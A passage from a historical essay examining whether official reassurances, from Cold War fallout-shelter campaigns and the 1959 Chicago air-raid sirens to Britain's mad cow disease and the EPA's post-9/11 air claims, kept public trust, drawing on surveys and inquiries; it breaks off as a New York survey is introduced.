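- *Life* magazine printed a letter from Kennedy that urged readers to take the issue seriously. Later accounts usually quote its cover as promising that 97 out of 100 people could be saved. American Heritage gives the magazine's estimate as 94 percent, on the condition that everyone had a shelter.
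- Kennedy said on October 5 that protection from fallout was "within reach of every American willing to face the facts and act".

The 12-mile claim can be checked with the cube-root rule. A 100-megaton bomb is 5,000 times as powerful as the 20-kiloton bomb behind the 1950 odds, and the cube root of 5,000 is about 17. Being 12 miles from the large bomb is therefore like being 0.7 miles from the small one, where the government's own table had put the chance of being killed at 50 in 100. That table described people caught without warning, and a shelter would improve the odds. But home fallout shelters were built to stop radiation, not to withstand blast or fire, and both would have been severe at that distance, so "excellent" was not a fair description of the odds.

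In the government's own shelter booklet, the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization had limited its promise to people with adequate shelter beyond the reach of blast and heat. Civil defense offices handed out 22 million copies after the July speech, so the condition missing from the slogans was in millions of homes. The shelters were also often inadequate. One civil defense official inspected 30 and found that 27 fell short of the minimum standard. Libby had made himself famous for a backyard shelter that cost $30, and a brush fire partly destroyed it.

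Scientists began to respond in November. Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute pointed out that a bomb exploded high in the air, as at Hiroshima, makes little or no fallout but starts fires. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, said that a 50-megaton bomb could start a firestorm 100 miles across and turn the shelters inside it into firetraps. He called fallout shelters "a hoax on public opinion". The physicist James Van Allen said that Libby's articles gave people "a false sense of security". In December, hundreds of Midwestern professors wrote to Kennedy that shelters were a "quack cure for cancer". The following spring, a group of Boston doctors argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the doctors left after an attack would be far too few to treat the injured.

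Some of the critics overclaimed too. Piel's firestorm assumed that the Soviet Union would use enormous bombs and explode them at the height that suited his argument. If it had instead attacked missile and bomber bases with ground explosions, fallout would have been the main danger for tens of millions of people, and decent shelters would have saved many of them. Nobody in 1961 could predict which attack would come, so an honest survival rate would have been a wide range with its assumptions stated, which neither *Life* nor Piel offered.

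The Department of Defense came closest in December with *Fallout Protection*, a 48-page booklet. Kennedy had asked Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, to give Americans the facts about thermonuclear attack. The booklet opens by admitting that a nuclear war would leave a tragic world, with devastation and death wherever blast and fire reached. It explains the weapons before shelters, and community shelters before private ones. It does well on the four questions, making a limited claim and stating its conditions. But it came out about three months after *Life*, when most people who would make up their minds already had.

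### How many people built shelters, and why so few

There were about 1,500 home shelters in the country when Kennedy took office. No reliable count exists for the period after that, but the number seems to have stayed small. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials gave out 260,000 copies of the shelter booklet and had received 19 applications for building permits by mid-November. A year after the speech, only 3,500 people nationwide had asked for a federally insured shelter loan. One manufacturer estimated in May 1962 that 600 of his competitors had gone out of business. These figures miss anyone who dug without a permit or paid cash, and contractors said nearly all their customers wanted the work kept secret.

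American Heritage attributes this to a growing shame about building shelters rather than to disbelief. In August a Texas hardware dealer told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbors out. A Jesuit priest then argued in print that a Christian could rightly shoot a neighbor who tried to force his way in. Other clergy were appalled. The Episcopal bishop of Washington said that the kind of man the world would need after an attack was the least likely to dig himself "a private mole-hole".

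Someone who refused to build a shelter because it was selfish may well have believed that it would work. The moral objection only has force if shelters work, since there would be no reason to shoot a neighbor to defend a useless one. Other people had practical reasons. Elk Grove Village, Illinois, was keen to build until it found that the water table was too high. But many people were indeed fatalistic, like the Omaha man who said that "we're all going to be dead in the first five minutes anyway".

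American Heritage mainly credits the clergy with ending the shelter craze. But its evidence is mostly newspaper quotations, and the Berlin crisis was winding down in the same weeks, which might have been enough to end the craze. Blanchard says public concern had almost returned to its earlier level by early 1962. The public shelter program continued. By the time of Kennedy's death in November 1963, surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces, owners had approved 70 million of them for use, and officials had stocked 14 million.

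### Crisis relocation

By the mid-1970s the shelter program had declined, and planners returned to evacuation. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, argued in 1975 that the Soviet Union might empty its own cities in a crisis to intimidate the United States, which should be able to respond in kind. He also argued that evacuating people when an attack looked likely would reduce deaths. The government paid for dozens of studies on traffic, food, medical care and electricity, and by 1977 planners were at work in nearly every state.

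The studies are less well remembered than T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense in the Reagan administration. In 1981 he told Robert Scheer, a reporter for the *Los Angeles Times*, that people should dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. Scheer took the title of his 1982 book, *With Enough Shovels*, from that remark.

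Jones was right that dirt protects against fallout. Less than four inches of packed earth stops half of the gamma radiation, so three feet lets through roughly one part in a thousand. In the 1950s, federal planners had already considered digging trenches beside the highways and covering them with tarpaper. But shielding from fallout does not support his claim that "everybody" would survive a nuclear war. A hole in the ground would not protect someone under the fireball. It also contains no food or clean water, and it would be hard to dig in Minnesota in January.

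In 1982 the administration asked for $252 million as the first installment of a seven-year program. Congress voted $147.8 million. The House Appropriations Committee said it wanted better civil defense but "does not believe that the 'crisis relocation' plan will work". The next year the Federal Emergency Management Agency proposed a plan for all kinds of emergencies, from tornadoes to nuclear attack. Two House subcommittee chairmen replied that the agency had changed the words and names but not the substance.

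Some local governments refused to take part, the best known being Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its city council would not plan for relocation and sent residents a booklet arguing that the only real protection was to get rid of nuclear weapons. Critics generally objected that the program would not work and that it made war more likely by persuading leaders that the country could survive one. A city could refuse for the second reason without any view about whether evacuation would work. The refusals therefore show that the government had failed to win consent for its policy, but they are weaker evidence that people thought officials were lying about evacuation.

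Crisis relocation does badly by Clarke's criteria for telling a working plan from a symbolic one. Nobody had experience of emptying most of a country's large cities at once and keeping the residents elsewhere for days or weeks. Americans do evacuate for hurricanes, so some of the techniques existed, but not on that scale. Relocation also differed from a hurricane evacuation because Soviet generals would notice it and might take it as a sign that the United States was about to attack.

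Supporters of civil defense had seen this problem years before. In 1966 a group that included Stewart Pittman, who had run the program under Kennedy, and the physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner wrote to President Johnson that the growing reliance on last-minute preparations was "a dangerous illusion", because in a fast-moving crisis a president might find such measures too provocative or alarming to order. Their objection applied to all last-minute measures, of which evacuation is the most visible.

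Jones still deserves some credit, because relocation might have saved a great many people if the president had several days' warning and was willing to use that time. But that is a lot to assume, and Jones didn't mention it.

### Did officials mean to deceive?

Historians disagree about how to interpret this record. Oakes argues that civil defense was a way of managing the public. The United States relied on the threat of nuclear war to contain the Soviet Union, and the threat was credible only if Americans would accept the risk of war, which they would do only if they thought they could survive it. So officials had to persuade them that they could, whether or not it was true.

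Blanchard, who worked for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, argues that civil defense could have saved tens of millions of lives and that every published government study from the period supports this. He says it failed because presidents lost interest, Congress refused the money and the agency had poor leaders. Yoshpe's history reaches much the same conclusion. Both men wrote for the agency that ran the program, so their claim that it would have worked with enough money calls for some caution. In *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), Edward Geist, a later historian without that tie, also treats the planners as mostly sincere.

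These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Oakes has evidence about Eisenhower and his Cabinet, who saw the secret estimates, while Blanchard's evidence is about the agency and its fights with Congress. A civil defense director in Ohio could be sincere while the president who praised his work had given up on it. Oakes has no document in which someone says that the public must be misled to keep deterrence going. The minutes and diary entries he cites prove private doubt, but he infers the motive from the strategy.

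Blanchard's own account also includes a fair amount of insincerity by officials. In early 1964 McNamara told Congress that fallout shelters could save more lives per dollar than further increases in the missile or air defense forces, but he then approved smaller and smaller budgets for them. Blanchard suspects that McNamara praised shelters mainly to hold up an antimissile system he didn't want, by insisting that shelters had to come first. That March a Senate subcommittee shelved the main shelter bill because the White House would not say it supported the bill. Pittman drafted a public statement that gave other reasons for the decision, to protect his staff's morale. In both cases officials misrepresented how much the government cared about improving the chance of surviving an attack, without having to misstate the chance itself.

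A third group of historians starts with the public. In *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006), Dee Garrison argues that civil defense never worked because citizens would not cooperate, and gives much of the credit to peace activists, many of them mothers, who refused to take shelter during the drills. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, makes the related argument that ordinary Americans learned a good deal of nuclear science and used it to push back against the government.

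Some of that science came from the government. *Unintended Protection Factor* (Heibel, 2023), a study of federal records and Chicago-area newspapers, concluded that official information about fallout helped turn people against official policy. To sell shelters, the government had to explain that fallout was dangerous, traveled far and lasted a long time. Readers could then work out what bomb tests in Nevada might be doing to them. Public opposition to testing grew from very little in the early 1950s to a great deal by the early 1960s, and in 1963 the United States stopped testing in the atmosphere.

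Heibel's master's thesis covers only one region and can't separate the effect of federal booklets from the effects of Bravo, the press or the scientists who campaigned against testing. The mechanism is still plausible, and it counts against the claim that civil defense collapsed because it lied. These readers believed what the government told them about fallout, but drew a conclusion that the government had not intended.

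## Surveys and siren studies: what Americans believed about civil defense

In the third week of December 1961, interviewers telephoned people in eight American cities and asked them about nuclear war and fallout shelters. Kennedy had given his shelter speech five months earlier, scientists had been attacking the program for weeks, and *Fallout Protection* was still about two weeks from reaching the public. If Americans already believed the government was lying to them about survival, their answers should show it.

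In *The Fallout Protection Booklet*, Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues (1963) reported on 3,514 interviews in eight cities, which the Office of Civil Defense paid for. They chose the cities for their size and location and took names from telephone directories, so they warned that the results could not be projected to the whole country with any statistical rigor. But answers were much the same from city to city, and similar to those in national polls.

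Respondents had learned a fair amount of what the government taught. Eighty percent knew that exposure to radiation doesn't always kill, and 72 percent knew that fallout from one bomb may cover thousands of square miles. Their most common mistakes made war or shelters seem worse than the government said they were. Only 13 percent accepted that an adequate family shelter could cost less than $300. Contrary to the booklet, nearly half thought that radioactivity would make the earth, or parts of it, uninhabitable for years or even centuries.

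The most revealing questions were about the respondents' own chances:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Would bombs or missiles fall on your community? | 70% |
| If they fell on or near it, could you do something now to protect yourself from blast? | 27% |
| And from fallout? | 36% |
| If they did not hit it directly, would fallout kill you or make you sick? | 77% |

Interviewers then asked about people far enough away to escape the blast. Forty-three percent of respondents thought such people would have a "very good chance" of avoiding serious radiation sickness if they had fallout shelters, and another 33 percent gave them "some chance".

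This is close to the limited promise in the official booklets. Most respondents accepted that promise but didn't think it applied to them, because they expected a bomb to hit their own city. Someone in Boston could believe the government's shelter booklet and still see no point in digging a shelter.

Berlo and colleagues also tried to combine their 14 factual questions into one or two scales, which works when a person's answer to one question helps predict their answers to the others. They needed 11 scales for the 14 questions, and another 14 for a set of 18 opinions. People who had concluded that civil defense was a fraud should have given gloomy answers throughout, and not many seem to have done so. The questions may have been poorly suited to making scales, but the result is at least some evidence against the idea that the public had reached a general verdict on what officials told it.

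Money looks like a bigger obstacle to shelter building than shame. In the opinion questions, 67 percent said that shelters cost more than most families could afford. Only 7 percent agreed that building one was wrong in the eyes of God, and 7 percent that only a coward would do it. These answers also count against the view that the clergy ended the shelter craze by making people ashamed. However, shame is hard to admit to an interviewer, and 59 percent did expect a shelter owner to have to fight off the neighbors.

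### Doubting shelters while trusting the president

In the same month, a second team from Michigan State University interviewed 149 of these people at greater length in five of the cities, again for the Office of Civil Defense. For *Civil Defense Belief Patterns* (MacLean, Danbury and Talbott, 1963), the team chose people who differed as much as possible in their views on how likely war was and whether they could protect themselves. The sample can therefore show which views people tended to hold together, but not how common any view was.

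Each person sorted 57 statements about shelters and radiation into 13 ranks, from those they most agreed with to those they most rejected. The researchers then grouped people who had sorted the statements similarly, and found four types. Two types favored shelters. One saw protection as a personal responsibility, and the other wanted to leave it to the government. The other two types opposed shelters, either because they thought shelters would do little good or because they left their fate to God.

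The people who thought shelters would do little good had rejected the official message outright. They agreed that all shelters do is make people think they are safe when they aren't, and they felt that nobody had told them nearly the full story about what a nuclear war would do. Yet the person they trusted most on civil defense was President Kennedy, who had started the shelter campaign. They also trusted McNamara, his secretary of defense. They had only moderate trust in civil defense officials, less than any other type of respondent had, and ranked the local civil defense director and a civil defense pamphlet below the acting head of the United Nations.

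Shelter supporters who took personal responsibility for protection also trusted Kennedy most, along with civil defense officials at every level. They rejected the head of SANE, a peace group that campaigned to end nuclear testing, but the skeptics trusted him much more than other people did.

It seems, then, that people could decide the message was wrong without turning against Kennedy for delivering it. They blamed the specialists a little and the president hardly at all. In the terms of the worked example about warnings, these skeptics did not treat Kennedy as a careless source, so they had no reason to discount a warning from him. His popularity may partly explain this, as may the politeness people show when a stranger asks about the president. The sample was small and hand-picked (149 people), so the finding is tentative, but it is the most direct evidence from the period on whether distrust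 spread from the message to the speaker.

All four types did share one complaint, about officials' indecision rather than lying. They agreed with a statement, written by the researchers, that there was "an awful lot of confusion" about the need for shelters and that government leaders couldn't seem to make up their own minds.

### Approval without action

In a third study a year later, between January and March 1963, Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research collected 1,828 interviews in nine communities in the Northeast. The Cuban missile crisis had ended a few months earlier. The communities ranged from Chicopee, Massachusetts, beside a bomber base, to Port Jervis, New York, which had little reason to fear a direct hit. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) summarizes the results. Most of the figures come from 1,382 householders chosen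 to represent their communities. The bureau also put a few of the same questions to a national sample.

| Early 1963, nine communities | Share |
|---|---|
| Favored building public shelters in their own community | 57% |
| Favored them if the federal or state government paid | about 75% |
| Had taken any action to prepare for a nuclear attack | 17% (12% nationally) |
| Had talked about shelters recently | 10% |

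About nine in ten people had an opinion on shelters, and six in ten of those generally favored them. Only 35 percent thought people in their neighborhood would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack, but 71 percent thought so if those people were in fallout shelters. Many still had doubts. Some questioned whether the shelters were strong enough, and others dreaded what they would find when they came out.

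Public belief in civil defense was strong in early 1963, so it probably never collapsed after the arguments of 1961, but it was probably never very deep either. When interviewers asked about the most important problems facing the community or the country, only three people brought up shelters or civil defense. Residents wanted hospitals and schools first. Levine and Modell also asked for an overall opinion of shelters twice, and a few minutes of questions about nuclear war in between made people more favorable.

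It's easy to say yes to a shelter in an interview, so it's natural to look at how many people built one. In 1962 about 1.4 percent of American households reported having a shelter. That would be some 770,000 of the country's roughly 55 million households, which seems high given that 3,500 people had asked for a federally insured shelter loan by that summer. Many of those households were probably counting a basement corner with some canned food. In the Columbia study, most people who had prepared had picked a part of the house to hide in, stored supplies, or both. Very few said they had built a shelter, and fewer still had built one that met government specifications.

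Even people who had made plans often did not carry them out. The Columbia team searched building inspectors' files and found 79 families who had taken out permits for shelters or otherwise planned to alter their property during a crisis. Only 43 reported finishing the work.

Shelter ownership is a poor measure of belief, though, because there are many other reasons not to build. Renters can't dig up the yard. A family may think that shelters work but that war won't come, or that a missile will land on their street if it does. Two-thirds of the people in the 1961 telephone survey thought shelters were beyond most families' means. Support also jumped when someone else would pay for public shelters, which suggests that cost mattered. So the 1.4 percent shows that the government failed to get people to act, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they believed the government.

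One pattern in the Columbia data does look like real doubt. Parents worried about nuclear war more than childless people did, but they were less likely to favor shelters. The same was true of married people compared with single people. Levine and Modell argue that those with the most people to look after were the most haunted by thoughts of annihilation, and saw the drawbacks of shelters more clearly than the benefits. The advertising had appealed most directly to these people.

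### Who stopped believing

Defenders of civil defense later argued that its opponents were few but vocal. In the Columbia results, opposition was indeed a minority view in early 1963, and strong opposition was rarer still. Levine and Modell ranked people by education, income and occupation, and those near the top were less likely to favor shelters than those near the bottom. This may help explain why the opponents were so easy to hear, since well-educated professionals write more letters to newspapers and sit on more city councils. The professors who wrote to Kennedy fit this pattern, as do the councillors of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who later refused to plan an evacuation.

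The silence of the program's supporters mattered as much as the noise of its "few but vocal" critics. In 1963 the Office of Civil Defense wanted money to create shelter space in public buildings that had none. Congress refused, even though three-quarters of the people in the nine communities would have welcomed shelters at state or federal expense. A congressman who voted no had little to fear from supporters who had not mentioned shelters to anyone for months.

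The loss of credibility that hurt civil defense in the early 1960s was mainly among scientists and other educated critics, and in Congress, where disbelief is hard to separate from reluctance to spend. Most of the public continued to approve of shelters. But this evidence covers only shelters and ends in March 1963, so it can't show what people thought of crisis relocation twenty years later, when the Soviet Union had far more weapons.

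Surveys that the civil defense agency paid for deserve some scrutiny, but academic researchers ran them and didn't hide bad news. Levine and Modell wrote that the government had virtually abandoned its campaign for family shelters "as a failure within half a year". If the surveys are biased, the bias is more in what the agency wanted to know. It wanted to promote its shelter program, so Berlo and colleagues asked which inducements might get people to build shelters, and defined a "favorable" belief as one consistent with developing a shelter program. They scored knowledge against the government's own booklet.

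These surveys are therefore decent evidence that many people thought shelters would help and wanted somebody to provide them, but poor evidence about credibility. Apart from the 149 interviews, they mostly asked people what they thought of shelters, and rarely whether they believed the officials who promoted them. Someone could also agree that a shelter helps beyond the blast zone without believing that nearly everyone could survive.

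### Chicago, September 22, 1959

How people respond to a siren is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell an interviewer, and Chicago produced such evidence by accident in 1959. The White Sox baseball team won its first league championship in 40 years with a night game in Cleveland. The city council had resolved that when this happened "bells ring, whistles blow, bands play and general joy be unconfined". Robert Quinn, the fire commissioner and acting director of the city's civil defense corps, took this to include the air-raid sirens. He had them sounded for five minutes at 10:30 p.m., about 40 minutes after the game.

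Quinn used the steady "alert" blast, which officially meant that an attack was possible but at least 31 minutes away. Citizens were to tune their radios to Conelrad, the emergency broadcasting system, at 640 or 1240 on the AM dial. He had notified the telephone company and the radio and television stations only a few minutes earlier. According to newspaper reports, telephone operators at first told anxious callers to take cover.

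Four graduate students at the University of Chicago, with a faculty adviser, the sociologist Elihu Katz, and the help of the National Opinion Research Center, obtained 241 interviews with heads of households across the city. The Disaster Research Group of the National Academy of Sciences provided most of the outside money. *Joy in Mudville* (Katz, Kessin and colleagues, 1960) openly describes the study's weaknesses. Interviewing began five weeks after the event and ran for another two months. Interviewers reached only about a third of the people originally selected and replaced the rest with neighbors. The sample matched the city fairly well on income and race but was somewhat better educated.

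About 83 percent of the household heads had heard the sirens. Roughly a third of them thought first of the ball game, another third of an air raid, and some 15 percent of a fire. Overall, about half considered at some point that the alert might be real. Among those who did and could say how sure they had been, a quarter had felt certain and another quarter almost or fairly certain. Katz and colleagues estimated that the heads of as many as 200,000 households had been at least fairly certain that the alert was real.

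Most people who thought of a raid gave up the idea within a minute or so, but 37 percent kept it for five to ten minutes. Among those who thought it might be a raid, 76 percent of the women and 42 percent of the men were badly scared. Asked why they had thought of an attack, the largest group said, in effect, that this is what air-raid sirens are for. Others had noticed that the city tested its sirens on Tuesday mornings and this was Tuesday night.

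By then Americans had heard almost a decade of civil defense publicity, and the hydrogen bomb had made much of it look absurd. Still, half of the Chicagoans who heard the sirens thought of an attack, even though there was a much happier explanation on television, so they probably hadn't learned to ignore civil defense.

### Why so few people took cover

Only six people did anything to protect themselves, about 6 percent of those who thought of a raid. One family got the children dressed and started collecting blankets, water and canned food to take under the stairs. Two people went down to their basements, one got the children out of bed, one hid under a table, and one ran around the house without knowing what to do. Five of the six were women with children.

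This number makes the public look more heedless than it was. The alert signal gave people half an hour, and the official instruction was to find out more. People roughly did that, though seldom in the approved way. Those who thought of a raid asked others in the room, looked out the window, turned on the radio or television, or went into the street. Almost nobody tuned to Conelrad, and only about one household head in four knew where to find it on the dial. About 10 percent of those who thought of a raid picked up the telephone, which civil defense rules forbade. Callers jammed the exchanges, and some people were even more frightened when they couldn't get a dial tone.

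Most people were reassured to find the lights on and the television stations still broadcasting, since stations were supposed to go off the air in an attack. Staying upstairs was a sensible response.

The interviewers also asked why people had not protected themselves. Many said they had never quite believed it was a raid, or that nothing else had confirmed the siren. But a sizable share said that nothing they could do would help, or that they didn't know what to do. People who had taken the warning seriously enough to be frightened gave these answers more often than people who hadn't been frightened.

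Nearly nine in ten respondents expected the enemy to bomb Chicago in an atomic attack, and 60 percent expected total destruction if it did. Yet when interviewers suggested that civil defense would be useless in helping civilians survive an atomic attack, two-thirds disagreed and only about a quarter agreed. Half said they would give two or three hours a week to train as civil defense workers, and people who thought civil defense useless were almost as willing as the others. Perhaps they were thinking of other cities, or of floods, or just felt that decent citizens ought to volunteer.

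This suggests a kind of harm that calculations about belief leave out. When a reassurance is discredited, people may still believe the warning but doubt the advice that comes with it. People who have been told for years that they can survive an attack, and have come to doubt it, may believe the siren but go back to bed because they see no point in sheltering in the basement. The Chicago study can't show that official overclaiming caused this fatalism. The hydrogen bomb could have caused it whatever officials said, and for people near the center of a target city, the fatalism may have been accurate.

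### Would they believe the next siren?

The newspapers were sure that Quinn had damaged the warning system. The *Chicago American* said the blasts had made the sirens less effective and guaranteed more confusion in a real emergency. The *Chicago Tribune* argued that an unannounced siren would soon mean nothing unless it was reserved for a single purpose. Letter writers brought up the boy who cried wolf. Quinn apologized for the scare but said anyone who had tuned to Conelrad would have known there was no raid. The state's civil defense director replied that blaming the public was "adding insult to injury".

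Katz and colleagues did not report how many people would believe another siren, the question that would have tested the carry-over most directly. They found that four out of five residents thought sounding the sirens had been a bad idea. About half would have accepted it with enough notice in the papers and on the air. When the interviewers asked what planners could learn from the episode, the largest group of replies concerned the misuse of the sirens, and the next largest concerned the public's ignorance of what to do. A few people said they would know what to do next time. But of all the people who knew the Conelrad frequencies, which the papers had printed that week, only two had learned them since the sirens sounded.

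The best comparison is with Oakland, California, where a short circuit set off the sirens at 10:42 on a May morning in 1955. A University of Michigan team studied the response for the Federal Civil Defense Administration. Most people in Oakland took the siren for a test or a mistake, and fewer of them thought of an attack than in Chicago, even though Oakland had no ball game to explain the noise. Katz and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the hour, because a strange noise is more alarming when the family is alone at night. They also noted that Oakland held many practice alerts, while Chicago had only its weekly test. Drills may have taught people in Oakland that sirens usually mean nothing, but the two cities differ in too many ways to be sure. Researchers have since asked whether false tornado warnings have a similar effect.

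Oakland residents were almost unanimous that civil defense was worthwhile, and Chicagoans were much more negative about it. Yet Oakland residents took their siren less seriously. This is the opposite of what we would expect if faith in the program made people heed the alarm, but the two studies worded their questions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

People's existing beliefs about the likelihood of war did seem to matter. *The Occasion Instant* (Mack and Baker, 1961), a short study for the National Academy of Sciences, examined how people responded to unexpected air-raid warnings. According to a summary on Bunk, a history website, belief in the probability of war was one of the most significant factors in whether someone took the signal seriously. The Oakland study had found the same thing. In Chicago, people who thought the international situation had worsened were more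 likely to think of a raid, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The earlier worked example can show how strong this effect might be. For the careless source, one false reassurance cut the ratio that measures a warning's force from 4.5 to 1.8. Take someone who still trusts the source but thinks there is only a 10% chance of danger. A warning brings that person to 33%. Someone who distrusts the source but starts at 30% ends up higher:

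$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.8}{0.3 \times 1.8 + 0.7} = \frac{0.54}{1.24} \approx 44\%$$

A source with a poor record can therefore still alarm people who were already worried, and even a trusted source may not alarm people who think the danger is remote.

Bunk objects that judging a siren by the state of the world is bad reasoning, because ordinary people have little idea what is happening abroad. In Chicago, for example, the sirens sounded during the week that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was touring the United States. Some residents decided that the Russians would never bomb the country while he was in it. A few suspected a plot in Moscow to attack America and get rid of Khrushchev at the same time.

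### Duct tape and the memory of duck and cover

In February 2003 the US government raised its terrorism alert level and advised households to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting so they could seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Comedians mocked the advice, which invited comparison with Bert the Turtle. But hardware stores in the Washington area sold out of duct tape, and within days the secretary of homeland security had to tell people not to start sealing their windows.

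The advice would have sounded flimsy even in a country that had never heard of civil defense. Some of the ridicule probably carried over from the Cold War, since the old films had given people a ready-made joke about officials who offer household remedies for mass destruction. The empty shelves show that the public can mock advice and follow it at the same time. As in Chicago, the jokes were mainly about the remedy, and the people who bought the tape took the threat seriously enough to spend money on it.

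In 2022 the historian Alex Wellerstein found that civil defense was still widely seen as discredited. In early 1963, when the program was running, a majority of Americans interviewed wanted more of it, so it must have lost at least some of its credibility later. The poor reputation belongs to the program and its advice, and people who laugh at *Duck and Cover* may still pay attention when a siren sounds.

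## Official inquiries into other reassurances that failed

No nuclear attack ever tested civil defense's reassurances, but other official reassurances were tested within days or years. When those failed, investigators with access to internal papers worked out what the officials had known.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease in cattle that newspapers called mad cow disease. Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. Officials did not know whether people could catch it from beef, and at first they said so privately. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes an under secretary at the Ministry of Agriculture who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

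The British government had some reason for optimism about BSE. Sheep get a similar disease called scrapie, and people had eaten mutton for centuries without apparent harm. In February 1989 a scientific working party said BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. That November the government banned the cattle tissues it thought most dangerous, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food.

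In May 1990 the news that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE alarmed the public. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. He then told the House of Commons that everyone could eat British beef safely, "adults and children alike", citing the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson (Hansard, 1990). Years later, Acheson admitted that he should not have said there was "no risk", because his advisers had told him the risk was remote (The Independent).

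His successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, defended the word "safe". In FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998), he says he meant that the risk was negligible, in the way that a safe driver may still have an accident. But we call drivers safe because of their record, and in 1990 nobody had a record of what happened to people who ate infected beef, since any human disease could take years to appear.

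On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that BSE was the likely cause of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a new brain disease found in ten young patients. It has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The claim that everyone could eat beef safely does badly on the four questions. Officials knew the risk was uncertain. Safety also depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned tissues, which ministers often didn't mention. In 1995 inspectors found carcasses with spinal cord still attached. Outsiders could hardly check the claim, because no test could reliably detect the disease in a live animal before it showed symptoms.

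A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, nevertheless concluded that the government had not lied. It found that ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not hide the growing scientific evidence, but it never told the public that human infection had come to seem more likely. Statements that beef was safe left out the conditions, which gave people the impression that humans could not catch BSE. The inquiry called this impression a significant factor in the public's sense of betrayal in 1996.

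### What people did after March 1996

British sales of beef products fell by about 40 percent almost at once, and by late April households were eating about a quarter less beef than a year earlier. Consumption recovered most of the loss over about two years, helped by low prices. When the government banned beef on the bone in December 1997, some shoppers hurried to buy ribs and T-bone steaks before the ban took effect. The government's own advisers thought the remaining risk was tiny, and these shoppers may simply have agreed with them, so the rush doesn't prove that people had stopped listening to warnings.

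A dispute over a vaccine provides better evidence of carry-over. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study, since retracted as fraudulent, that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Health officials said the vaccine was safe, and they were right. Among two-year-olds in England, uptake fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to about 80 percent in 2003–04. Commentators often said that parents remembered the assurances about beef. The Wakefield study and the press coverage could have caused the fall on their own. If the beef episode did contribute, it did so by making people doubt a later *reassurance*. The worked example predicts this doubt whether people think officials are careless or biased toward calm, so the vaccine dispute can't show whether people would also have discounted a warning.

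Resentment over BSE lasted for years. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), a member said that farmers and victims' families felt "bitterly betrayed" because nobody who had been in office would apologize or explain. By then the government had moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also looked after farmers, to a new Food Standards Agency. Its chairman, Sir John Krebs, told Just Food that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so".

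Surveys in six European countries in late 2002 found the British among the most confident that their food was safe. Their confidence had recovered faster than the asymmetry principle would lead us to expect. But confidence in food isn't the same as confidence in ministers, and the recovery had several possible causes, including the new agency, strict controls on cattle and fewer deaths than many people had feared.

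### The air after the World Trade Center attack

On September 18, 2001, a week after the attack on the World Trade Center, Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assured New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *World Trade Center Rescue Workers Believed EPA, Ended Up Sick* estimates that the collapsing towers had released nearly 2,000 tons of asbestos, along with hundreds of thousands of tons of concrete dust.

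The EPA's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog that can examine the agency's records, published its findings in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003). The Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports* quotes the report's finding that the agency "did not have sufficient data and analyses" to call the air safe, and had yet to monitor soot, dioxin and some other pollutants adequately. ISHN's *EPA misled public on Ground Zero air quality* adds that the agency took no samples of pulverized concrete and glass until 10 to 15 days after the attack. It didn't have the results until early October, about two weeks after Whitman's statement.

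The inspector general also found that the White House Council on Environmental Quality had persuaded the agency to add reassurance to its press releases and remove cautions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA's 9/11 Air Ratings Distorted, Report Says*, a draft for September 16 warned that the air near the site might contain unsafe levels of asbestos. After the council commented, the published version said that the air met workplace standards and was no cause for public concern.

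President Bush's environmental adviser justified the White House's involvement on national security grounds. In the Southeast Missourian's *White House influenced EPA post-9/11 air quality reports*, Marianne Horinko, the EPA's acting head in 2003, denies there was pressure. She says the agency relied on its best judgment and the best data it had, and that the White House only wanted to prevent a "Tower of Babel" of conflicting measurements. Several agencies were taking samples and needed to agree on which standards to use, which is a good reason to coordinate but doesn't explain why anyone had to delete a warning.

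The inspector general, Nikki Tinsley, criticized what the agency told people, but in her *Statement of Nikki L. Tinsley, Inspector General, U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), she says its staff did "a commendable job" in an unprecedented disaster.

Some conditions on the reassurance reached the public, but unevenly. Press releases generally left out short-term health effects and the risk to sensitive groups, while spokespeople mentioned both aloud. The releases told residents they could clean their own homes with "appropriate" vacuum filters but didn't specify which ones. By late October, Whitman was on television recommending professional cleaning. The agency put extensive data on its website, so an expert could check some of its claims, but not those for which it had no data yet.

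Medical studies later found serious harm, most clearly among people who had worked at the site. In the first year after exposure, firefighters lost about as much lung function as people normally lose in 12 years, and most did not recover it. Some residents and office workers caught in the dust developed asthma. The EPA's reassurance was mainly about the air in the surrounding city, so the firefighters' illnesses don't show how wrong it was.

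### What New Yorkers believed

The inspector general's office also mailed a questionnaire to 10,000 New York addresses. The results are in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Survey of Air Quality Information Related to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003):

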